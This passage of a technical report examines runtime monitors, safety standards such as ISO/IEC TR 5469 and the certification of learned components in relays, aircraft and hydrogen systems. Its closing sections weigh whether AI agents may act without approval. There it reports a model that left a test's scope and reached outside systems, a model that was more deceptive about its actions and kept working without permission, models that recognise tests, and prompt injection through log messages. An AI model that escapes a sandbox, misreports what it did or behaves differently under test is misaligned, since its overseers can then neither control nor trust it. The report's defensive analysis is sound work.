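The system passed all 14 test points during five flights in September 2024, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. When the pilot demanded far more than the permitted 4 g, the measured force exceeded the limit by only a fraction of a g. If the 14 tests had been a random sample, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the system fails less than about 19 percent of the time. In these flights, the system supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network.

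Engineers don't necessarily rely on runtime assurance alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft as wingman to another. The design adds separate safety trips at the edge of a restricted flight envelope and a safety pilot who can take control at any time.

### When the monitor misses the danger

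A handover helps only if the monitor measures the danger, acts in time and has a safe state to go to.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that monitoring a vehicle's physical safety is not enough to catch faulty high-level commands. A car can keep its distance from every obstacle while following the wrong route. Similarly, a monitor at a battery plant can measure normal voltage and current there while the plant overloads a line 100 km away.

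The monitor may also receive the same wrong measurement as the controller, such as the false 57 Hz reading at Blue Cut. The runway system reduces this risk by using independent sensors. Cofer still asks whether engineers can always make the monitors and backup easier to verify than the network.

Simplex may not work for fault detection. To check whether a detector's trip was correct, a monitor would have to determine whether there was a fault, and a monitor that could do that could replace the detector. Simplex is better suited to problems where the danger is easier to recognise than the right response. In voltage control, for example, a monitor can measure high voltage directly, even if it is hard to choose the best output for each of a hundred plants.

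### When the handover comes too late

Suppose a learned controller manages the reactive power of several plants on a 400 kV network where generators trip at 440 kV. A monitor can hand control to a simple backup controller, which needs three seconds to stop a voltage rise. If the voltage rises by 2 kV per second in the worst case, the monitor must hand over by 440 − (2 × 3) = 434 kV. But if normal operation extends to 435 kV, as it did in Spain in 2025, the monitor will sometimes hand over when nothing is wrong. A threshold of 436 kV would avoid this, but the voltage could then reach 442 kV. The engineer needs a faster backup, a lower operating limit or a higher trip setting.

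The designers also have to know which states the simple controller can recover from, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this as the main constraint on safe switching. The monitor hands over needlessly if they underestimate this recoverable region, and too late for recovery if they overestimate it. Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks the pendulum's present state, not the state after the next command, so one bad command could in theory carry the pendulum out of the region. This never happened in their experiments, partly because their estimate of the region was cautious.

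A breaker leaves even less room for correction, because nobody can recall a trip once the contacts start to part. Any check on a learned detector's trip signal therefore has to finish before the signal reaches the breaker. Ladkin likewise argues that safety functions must sit between an adaptive controller and the equipment it moves.

A backup can also be out of service when it is needed. In 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Ladkin, the car had an automatic braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but that system had been disabled in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

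### When there is no safe state

In the pressure vessel example, closing the feed valve is safe whether or not the alarm was justified. The F-16's backup was a turn because an aircraft in flight can't stop. Stopping an aircraft on a runway is possible but hazardous, so Cofer's system has an intermediate command to slow down, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates.

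On a grid, disconnection can be the most dangerous response. Suppose 50 solar plants each absorb 20 Mvar of reactive power, and losing 100 Mvar of this absorption raises the voltage by 1 kV. Each plant has a learned controller and a monitor that disconnects the plant at 438 kV. If the voltage reaches 438 kV at ten plants and 437 kV at the other 40, the ten disconnect and the grid loses 200 Mvar of absorption. The voltage at the other 40 rises to 439 kV, so they disconnect too, which adds another 8 kV. The result resembles the Iberian blackout, even though every monitor worked as designed.

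A better fallback would keep each plant connected under an ordinary voltage controller. Engineers would still have to simulate all 50 plants switching to that controller at the same time.

A line relay has no harmless default, since tripping and not tripping can both be wrong. If measurements differ too much from the detector's training data, a monitor can disconnect the detector and leave the conventional relay to protect the line. But if the utility installed the detector because that relay misses faults near inverters, the line is again inadequately protected. The engineer could add a delayed undervoltage element as a backup. If the grid can spare the line, operators could also reroute its power and take it out of service until the detector is working again.

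## Certifying machine learning in a safety function

Fixed logic can limit a learned component from outside, but sometimes the learned component has to be part of the safety function, for example because nothing else can recognise the hazard. An independent assessor must then decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers read IEC 61508 as advising against AI even for diagnostics. Developers therefore tend to split the system so that a conventional monitor takes on the safety requirements. When such a split is impossible, it remains unclear what an assessor should accept.

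### What an assessor cannot trace

An assessor normally traces each requirement from the specification to the code and then to a test. Suppose a requirement is "trip for earth faults of up to 50 ohms". In conventional software, the assessor can find the lines that implement it. Developers of a learned detector instead express the requirement as several hundred waveforms labelled "fault", and training spreads the influence of those waveforms over all the weights.

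The main international guide to this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose text India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes how safety measures inside a learned component interfere with one another. In a conventional relay, a developer can add a check for a blown fuse and test it separately. If the developer instead adds 500 recordings of blown fuses to the training data, nobody can be sure that the network will learn to ignore blown fuses, or that it won't get worse at detecting short circuits.

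Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise, is also nearly useless. A typical neural network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can run almost all the code while revealing very little about when the network will trip.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies a learned component by its role, which it calls the usage level, and by how well existing methods can provide evidence for the component. The examples below apply its definitions to protection and process plants.

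| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that orders a trip |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network that checks sensors for defects |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | A program that proposes test cases |
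| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the plant needs a shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A fuel-saving model on an isolated computer |

The technology class depends on the available evidence. Developers can build and review a Class I component under existing functional safety standards. For a Class II component, those standards are sufficient only when supplemented with additional methods. No known methods are sufficient for a Class III component.

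At levels A1 to C, a Class I component follows the existing standards, and a Class II component needs an "appropriate set of requirements" as well. TR 5469 offers no route for Class III at these levels. At level D, any class is acceptable because the component can't affect the safety function. Only level D permits learning in service.

Engineers can treat a learned component as Class I if they can analyse and verify its learned parameters. A single current threshold fitted to fault records would qualify, and so might a small decision tree like the one in the Californian voting scheme. But TR 5469 warns that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand.

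One product can also contain components of different classes. The software library that multiplies and adds a network's weights may be Class I, while the network itself is Class II or III.

The scheme is most useful for finding out whether a component affects the safety function at all. It is less useful after that, because its table has the same entry for every Class II component from A1 to C. A network that orders a trip and one that occasionally changes the demand rate both need "appropriate" requirements, and the developer has to work out how different those should be.

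### The evidence that TR 5469 suggests

For a Class II component, developers consider data collection, training and operation separately. At each stage they list the properties they need, choose methods for achieving them and set acceptance criteria. The complete argument must also satisfy the risk limits that apply to any technology.

The data have to satisfy four criteria, which for a fault detector could mean the following:

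1. The data include every hazardous situation in the hazard analysis, such as a fault during a power swing.
2. For each situation, they cover the reasonable variations, such as different fault resistances and locations.
3. There are enough varied examples of each situation to cover the states the detector may encounter.
4. The detector gives the same answer when an input changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as by a little measurement noise.

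The number of tests depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required. SIL 2 requires a detector to miss fewer than 1 in 100 faults. Showing this with 99 percent confidence takes 459 test faults, or 9,180 if the claim has to hold separately for each of 20 kinds of fault.

Developers can compare two versions of a detector when they don't know the right answers to all the tests. But TR 5469 points out that versions trained on the same data are likely to fail the first two criteria together. If the data contain no faults during power swings, both versions may give the same wrong answer, much as three relays with the same wrong setting would.

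Simulation can supply rare cases, but someone then has to verify the simulator and compare its results with physical tests. Tools that show which inputs influenced a decision can help an assessor find a mistake, but they don't justify the network by themselves, because an explanation of some layers may leave out what the others do. Smaller networks are preferable if they meet the other objectives, since large ones can be too sensitive to their inputs.

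Some of the supporting standards are recent or unfinished. TR 5469 refers developers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series for data quality. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed Parts 1 and 3 of that series as published and Parts 2, 4, 5 and 6 as forthcoming.

### Classifying a hydrogen leak forecaster

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen is flammable at concentrations of 4 to 75 percent in air, and a leak can build up in the enclosed space around a ship's tank connections. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the concentration reaches 4 percent. The learned system forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act sooner and avoid the shutdown.

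Several small neural networks estimate the leak rate from early sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives the uncertainty of each prediction, then forecasts the concentration at different places. The design also checks for damaged sensor data and monitors for inputs unlike the training data.

In tests, the average error was 0.052 grams per second for the leak rate and about 0.018 for the concentration. If the second figure is a volume fraction, the concentration forecast is off by an average of 1.8 percentage points, a large error when the flammable limit is 4 percent. The measurements came from an open-ended rectangular channel because the researchers knew of no open data set from a ship's tank connection space.

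Flehmig and colleagues assign the forecaster to level D because the shutdown has its own conventional controller. Level C seems more accurate because the forecaster is meant to reduce the number of shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system.

Suppose that one leak a year would reach 4 percent if the operators did nothing, and that the shutdown fails on 0.5 percent of demands.

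| Operators' response | Leaks they stop | Demands on the shutdown | Uncontrolled leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the forecaster | 50% | One every 2 years | One in 400 years |
| With good forecasts | 90% | One every 10 years | One in 2,000 years |
| With falsely reassuring forecasts | 20% | Four every 5 years | One in 250 years |

The shutdown is equally reliable in all three cases, but the risk differs eightfold. The forecaster and the shutdown can also use the same sensors. A shared sensor that reads too low could both reassure the operators and delay the shutdown.

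At level C, the forecaster is not allowed to keep learning after installation, and its developers need additional evidence if it is in Class II, as it probably is. Engineers can't check it by reading its weights, but they can compare its forecasts with measured leaks and check its margins of uncertainty. For example, if a 95 percent margin contains the real concentration in only 80 of 100 tests, the margin is too narrow.

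The present data would fail the first criterion for use on a ship, because an open-ended channel doesn't reproduce a ship's ventilation or equipment layout. The owner would need measurements or validated simulations of the real space.

Forecast errors matter much less if the owner takes no credit for the forecaster when calculating risk. If the shutdown is designed to handle one demand a year, an uncontrolled leak would occur about once in 200 years even if the operators never acted. If that risk is tolerable, a bad forecast can't make it intolerable by misleading the operators.

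If the owner let the forecaster trigger the shutdown itself, the forecaster would move to level A1. The conventional 4 percent trip should then stay in place, and either one should be able to close the valves on its own, so that the forecaster couldn't prevent a necessary shutdown. If the forecaster replaced the conventional trip, its developers would have to show that it meets the full SIL requirement.

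### Criticism of TR 5469 and its successor

Flehmig and colleagues call TR 5469 an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. Nemko, a certification company, notes that the report doesn't quantitatively map AI methods to SILs. An assessor therefore can't use it to conclude that a particular set of tests is enough for SIL 2. Klüver and colleagues describe a proposal, AI-SIL, that bases the rigour of development on the required SIL, the complexity of the input and the unpredictability of the output. Developers could use it to determine how much work to do, but it wouldn't give them a failure probability either.

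Ladkin's more basic objection is that TR 5469 doesn't cover adaptive flight controllers. He understands it to describe a conventional algorithm that consults a learned model and typically produces a prediction. In adaptive flight control, the learned part helps issue the commands that move the aircraft. NASA tested such a system on a modified F-15 in the early 2000s, partly to keep the aircraft controllable after damage.

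Part of this objection does not apply to the published text, whose wording differs from the passages Ladkin quotes. The published text describes a model whose parameters contain the learned knowledge, which fits a controller with frozen weights. A controller that keeps learning in flight still does not fit the scheme, because level A1 permits learning only during development.

TR 5469 contains no mandatory requirements, so nobody can certify a product as complying with it. Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations may still treat such documents as the profession's view of good practice.

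The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts. The committee vote on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft in October 2026, so its contents may change.

ISO/IEC plans Part 2 as guidance on risk factors, methods and architectures. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, and BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed from the original document. The series will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. The public descriptions list these topics but don't specify the tests a developer must pass, so a buyer can't yet use "complies with TS 22440" as a meaningful requirement.

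### Aircraft and road vehicles

A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes systems that assist people (level 1), systems that work in a team with people (level 2) and more autonomous systems (level 3). The paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. A network that tripped equipment without supervision would probably belong to level 3, so a developer could not rely on this guidance alone to justify it.

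EASA asks the applicant to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. For a camera that finds a runway, these might include the aircraft's height, the angle of approach, the light and the weather. The applicant then shows that the data are complete and representative for that domain, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. The guidance covers models whose parameters are frozen before approval and excludes learning in service.

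According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, didn't discourage AI because it didn't mention it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills that gap. Under it, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and the data requirements from the intended function and operating conditions. If the car must detect pedestrians at night, for instance, developers have to specify what night-time images they need and check whether any are missing.

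Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers also monitor the system after the sale and have to assess the safety of a retrained model before they release it. This suits cars, because a large fleet quickly collects data on unusual cases. A utility with a few relays that use machine learning would wait much longer for the same information.

For a learned relay, the most useful idea in both documents is the explicit operating domain, which could include the line's length, the connected sources and the range of fault resistance. Operators would then know that adding a battery plant had taken the relay outside its approved conditions, even if its software hadn't changed.

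### What formal proof can establish

Tests cover selected inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one unchanged. Suppose a very small network calculates a trip score from a current I, in kiloamperes:

score = max(0, I − 2) − max(0, I − 5)

Below 2 kA, both units output zero and the score is 0. From 2 to 5 kA, only the first unit is active, so the score is I − 2, which is at most 3. Above 5 kA, the score is (I − 2) − (I − 5), which is 3. The score therefore never exceeds 3.

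Researchers applied the same principle to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. As a smaller replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with 300 of these units. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

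A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program that rules out large groups of combinations without checking each one. It proved, for example, that some of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For a rule about continuing a weak left turn, it found an input that made a network give the wrong advice. Ordinary testing could easily have missed that input.

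These proofs relate a network's inputs to its scores. They don't cover a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice, so they don't show that two aircraft will never collide. They also generally assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results.

Newer tools can handle much larger networks, including some with millions of weights, and developers have compared them in an international competition since 2020. For large networks, they mostly prove local stability, for example that the answer won't change if each measurement in one recording changes by up to 1 percent. TR 5469 describes measuring such safe margins as an emerging discipline. Even a proof for 10,000 recordings doesn't cover a fault that resembles none of them, so these tools still can't show that a large network will detect every fault.

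A utility could ask for a proof that a small detector network never trips while the current stays below 400 A and the voltage stays above 95 percent of normal. An engineer can write that condition precisely, and the proof would guarantee security in ordinary operation. Proving that the network trips for every real fault is much harder because nobody can write down the set of all fault waveforms. ACAS Xu's developers had an advantage here because they could check the networks' advice against the original table.

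### What a SIL certificate covers

A SIL certificate advertised for a product that contains AI may cover only the processor, the software library or a conventional monitor beside the neural network. A buyer should ask whether the assessor accepted the network's decision as part of the safety function and, if so, for which function and version.

Klüver and colleagues are testing a network that learns the fault-free operation of a mine's hoist and monitors it for deviations. The hoist's safety signals already go through two conventional channels that check each other, and the researchers compare the network with those established methods. The network is a prototype for additional monitoring and does not replace a SIL-rated function.

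The network is also unusually readable. Experts enter a value for the link between each input and each output, and a fixed formula turns it into a weight. For example, a value of 0.8, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an importance factor of 1, gives a weight of 0.08. An assessor can recover the expert's value from the weight, which is impossible with an ordinary deep network. A SIL certificate for this design would therefore be weak evidence that a deep network could be certified.

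### European law

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, as Klüver and colleagues note, counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. If machine learning gives that component "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent notified body must take part in the assessment, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard.

The regulation also requires a self-evolving machine's control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It is less clear whether a network with frozen weights counts as "self-evolving", since its rule was learned but no longer changes. A manufacturer should settle this with a notified body before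 designing the product.

Most line relays that use machine learning would fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which doesn't cover high-voltage switchgear. They may still come under the AI Act, which classifies AI safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk. The Act also classifies AI safety components of certain products as high-risk if those products already need an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

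*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the start of the high-risk duties has moved to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machine builders should also check how the amended Act divides responsibilities with the Machinery Regulation.

The AI Act does not prohibit learning in service. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, but a provider can define certain changes in advance and include them in the initial assessment. For a relay, the provider might ask to let the reach vary between 22 and 33 ohms, and an assessor could check that whole range. Nobody can yet state such a range for the weights of a large neural network.

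## Deciding whether an opaque AI system may act without approval

No standard yet gives an assessor a way to accept a large neural network as a safety function, so the equipment's owner often has to decide whether to let one act alone. A company faces the same decision when it considers giving an AI agent control over part of its computer network. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out. Many agents run on large language models, which are opaque systems that produce text and commands in response to written input.

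### Six conditions for acting alone

Protection engineers let a relay or a shutdown valve act alone when it meets six conditions, at least approximately.

1. **Measurable trigger:** the device acts on a quantity it can measure, such as a current above 600 A.
2. **Short list of actions:** a relay can open its breaker and do little else.
3. **Known safe state:** closing a feed valve leaves the vessel safe even if the alarm was false.
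4. **Logic checked in advance:** someone has compared the rule with its specification before the device goes into service.
5. **Record of demands:** the owner knows how often the device had to act and how often it failed.
6. **Control of changes:** nobody alters the logic or settings without a review and new tests.

Even ordinary relays don't fully meet all six conditions. Disconnecting a healthy line is safe only if the grid can spare it, and the misoperation record omits the many times a relay correctly did nothing. The conditions also depend on one another. A record of demands is useful evidence only while the logic stays the same, and engineers can study the consequences of every action only if there are few possible actions.

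### An agent that isolates computers

Suppose a company has 5,000 computers and an agent that reads their security logs. When the agent flags a computer as controlled by an attacker, it can isolate that computer by cutting every network connection except the one security staff use for repairs.

The company can measure some signs that an attacker controls a computer, though it can't measure that control directly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises organisations to watch for unusual bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outbound traffic, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The company could let the agent isolate a computer only if the computer's security tool has stopped or the computer has sent ten times its usual amount of data in an hour. The agent then couldn't isolate a computer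 that shows neither sign, even if an attacker controls it.

The agent can meet the second condition fully if ordinary software enforces it. Its account should have permission for one command, and the network should block all others. Limiting how many servers the agent can isolate at once also makes the consequences easier to check. A group of 200 servers has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of isolated and connected servers. If the agent can isolate at most three at a time, only 1,333,500 combinations have at least one server isolated, and a program could check each against a list of the services the company needs.

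Whether isolation is a safe state depends on the computer. An employee whose laptop loses its connection may lose an hour's work. If the agent isolates the computer that shows operators the state of a power grid, the operators may be as poorly informed as FirstEnergy's were in 2003. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which computers the agent may isolate. It also has to limit how many the agent may isolate per hour, because a faulty software update could make all 5,000 computers look infected at once. A limit of 20 an hour would prevent the agent from shutting down the company, but the agent would then be unable to contain an attack that infected more than 20 computers in an hour.

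The agent fails the fourth condition because nobody can read its decision rule. It also may not be deterministic. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) explains that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same logs could lead the agent to isolate a computer one time and not the next. Engineers can fully check only the limits around the model, such as the trigger rule, the list of permitted computers and the hourly limit.

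A record of demands takes time to build. By the formula for failure-free demands, the agent would have to catch 459 intrusions in a row to show with 99 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Few companies face that many, so most would have to pool their records or stage attacks. False isolations accumulate faster. If the agent judges each of the 5,000 computers once an hour, it makes 43.8 million judgements a year. If it wrongly isolated a computer after one in every 100,000 judgements, it would isolate about 438 healthy computers a year. If it also caught five real intrusions in that year, only about 1 percent of its isolations would be correct.

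That may still be acceptable for laptops. If each false isolation wastes an hour of work, the agent is worth using when stopping an intrusion saves more than about 88 hours of work. The same error rate on servers that customers depend on could do far more harm than the attacks.

An outside provider often runs the model, so the contract should let the company decide when the model changes and keep one version while it tests the next. The agent's written instructions, its permissions and the format of the logs are settings too, and changing any of them can change its decisions.

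| Condition | Line relay | Agent that isolates computers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Yes | Only if a fixed rule must also be satisfied |
| Short list of actions | Yes | Yes, if other software refuses everything else |
| Known safe state | If the grid can spare the line | For most laptops, but not for computers that run machinery |
| Logic checked in advance | Yes for the trip rule | No for the model, yes for the limits around it |
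| Record of demands | Yes, pooled over many units | Slowly, and for one version at a time |
| Control of changes | Yes | Yes, if the company chooses the version |

A company could reasonably let such an agent isolate laptops, because the limits ensure that a decision no one can interpret loses at most about an hour's work. It should not let the agent isolate computers that control machinery, because wrongly isolating one may cause an accident.

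Unlike a relay, the agent also depends on a supply of tokens, the small units of text by which providers commonly charge for language models and limit each customer's use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes a "denial-of-tokens" attack, in which an attacker uses up an organisation's allowance, perhaps by sending automated requests to its public chatbot. The agent could then stop working just before the real attack. CISA and four allied agencies advise organisations to prioritise cyber defence when allocating tokens, and advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks.

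### Where the precedent fails

The isolating agent is deliberately narrow, but many other agents can write and run their own commands, so nobody can list their possible actions in advance. In July 2026, an unreleased model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went beyond the scope of an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed-off environment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find the gaps.

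A short list of actions is therefore only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Unlike a relay, a capable agent can search for a way around its restrictions, and it may find a permission that someone forgot to remove. In October 2026, American agencies advised developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

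Open-ended actions also make it hard for an assessor to define the system being assessed. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too small, and must deal with risks they can't control if it is too large. For a relay, the boundary might enclose the relay, its wiring and the breaker, but it is much less clear where to draw it for an agent that can reach thousands of other computers.

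Stopping an agent can be unsafe as well. Suppose an agent is changing the passwords on 100 servers after an attack, and a monitor stops it after 50. Each program can then reach only half of the servers, depending on whether it uses the old password or the new one. A breaker has no comparable halfway state that an operator must repair by hand. The company would need a fixed program that can finish or undo the change even when the agent has failed.

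Another difference is that an attacker can choose the agent's inputs. Lightning is no more likely to strike where a relay is weak, so past faults are a fair guide to future ones. If an agent misjudges one pattern of activity in a million and the patterns come at random, it will fail once in a million demands. But an attacker who finds that pattern can use it every time, so the formula for failure-free demands gives no useful limit on how often the agent will fail. Long points out that safety engineers usually concentrate on a system's intended use rather than on hostile use.

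An attacker could also trick the agent into isolating a healthy server, using the company's own protection to cause an outage. One way is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a log message. The trigger rule, the list of permitted computers and the hourly limit should not depend on the model, so that they still hold during such an attack.

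Prompt injection complicates record-keeping too. The American agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. (They write "SI control incident" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports, the president ordered them in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so the definition excludes them. This helps investigators separate causes, but a company that counted only control incidents would underestimate how often its agent isolates the wrong computer. The agencies also define near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. In this respect their record would be better than NERC's, which omits a relay's failure if another relay trips in time.

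### When the evidence expires

Engineers already know that a software change can weaken the evidence that a relay works as intended. Language models change more often, and a newer one isn't always safer. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more inclined to continue a task without asking for permission. A company that had tested an agent on the older model would have been wrong to assume that the upgrade was at least as safe.

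Suppose companies that share their records see a total of 50 intrusions a month, and their provider replaces the model every month. Even if a version catches all 50, the companies can conclude with 99 percent confidence only that its miss rate is below about 9 percent. If they kept one version for a little over nine months and it missed nothing, they could conclude with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 1 percent.

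A language model may also recognise a test. A relay responds the same way to a test set and a real line if both give it the same currents. An agent reads much more than a few measurements, and details such as invented company names may reveal that an attack is staged. If the agent is more careful during tests, the results will make it look safer than it is in service.

OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation is evidence that a leading developer is concerned about models behaving differently when they recognise a test, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Even partial recognition could greatly weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose an agent passes 4,603 tests, recognises 90 percent of them and always behaves well when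 it does. Only the other 460 tests show how it behaves in service, and they support a failure rate below 1 in 100, whereas all 4,603 would have supported one below 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, the results don't show how it behaves in service.

The company can reduce this problem by running the agent on real logs without permission to isolate anything. The agent then responds to real conditions, although it might still infer that it has no authority. NamPower similarly observed its new relays during a real fault before connecting them to the breakers. Staff should judge the agent by the network's records, because GPT-6.1 Astra's deception shows that they can't rely on a model's account of what it did.

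### The cost of waiting for a person

One argument for letting agents act without approval is the speed of attacks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The techniques were familiar, but the attackers could move faster and reach more organisations. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a system offline can still take an hour.

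An hour may be far too long to decide. MeriTalk cites research by Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If the company takes an hour, the attacker can use those credentials for 52 minutes. Elastic benefits from demand for faster defences, so its figure deserves some caution, but an hour would be too slow even if the true average were half an hour.

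Faster containment may be possible without an agent. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA's recommendations include naming, before an attack, the people who may contain it, which is also a form of advance authorisation. If most of the hour is spent finding a manager to approve the isolation, naming an analyst on each shift could remove most of the delay without giving a machine any authority.

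Some threats are also hard to describe in a fixed rule. During normal working hours, an attacker with a stolen password may open files that the employee is allowed to open. Only the combination of these actions is suspicious. CISA says that automated attackers try a greater variety of paths into a network, so a company that relies on rules will probably miss some of them. A learned detector can at least combine weak signs of an attack, as it can combine weak signs of a broken conductor when the current is too low to trip an overcurrent relay.

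Human approval is also an imperfect safeguard. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Both warnings weaken the case for requiring a person to approve every action, since a tired analyst who approves hundreds of isolations a week may stop checking them. Neither warning is evidence that an agent would decide better, and an agent that makes many false isolations would add to the analyst's work.

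Roth prefers to give attackers fewer targets. He wants companies to justify every connection, feature and outside supplier, and to withdraw some services entirely. This is close to the protection engineer's preference for simple logic, because neither a person nor an agent has to make a decision during an attack about a service that is already switched off.

### Choosing what to compare the agent with

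A learned system looks most useful when its developer compares it with no protection at all. Suppose a company faces 20 intrusions a year. A fixed rule would stop 12, and analysts would stop 3 of the other 8 in time, for a total of 15. An agent working alone would stop 16: 10 that the rule would also stop, 3 that the analysts would stop, and 3 that neither would. The agent would also isolate 400 healthy computers.

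| Protection without the agent | Stopped without the agent | Stopped with the agent added | How much worse an intrusion must be than a false isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 25 times |
| Fixed rule | 12 | 18 | 67 times |
| Fixed rule and analysts | 15 | 18 | 133 times |

The company should compare the agent with whatever protection it would have otherwise. If a fixed rule already catches an attack, such as one that encrypts hundreds of files a minute, the agent adds no benefit by catching it too. Comparing the agent with no protection is right only when no rule covers the threat and nobody would respond in time. The right comparison can change during the day. The last row may apply while analysts are at work and the second row at night, so the company might let the agent act alone only when nobody is on duty.

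### Official guidance on industrial equipment

Operational technology is the computers and devices that control physical processes, including protective relays and safety controllers. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, issued voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, partly because a model may invent plausible but false information.

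The agencies don't reject all learned logic near machinery, and they note that some industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. But they advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They also want owners to define safe limits, log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and know how many false alarms to expect relative to real events. These recommendations cover most of the six conditions, but owners still have to choose the numbers.

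The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. Waiting for a person adds more delay, so human approval can't make AI suitable for clearing a fault in 80 ms. In practice, this means leaving fast actions to fixed logic.

A second guide, from May 2026, covers AI agents more generally. CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, where an agent gains permissions its owner didn't intend, among the risks. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises the advice to deploy agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. In the example, the company would start with laptops and consider servers only after studying the record.

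### Safety cases for frontier AI

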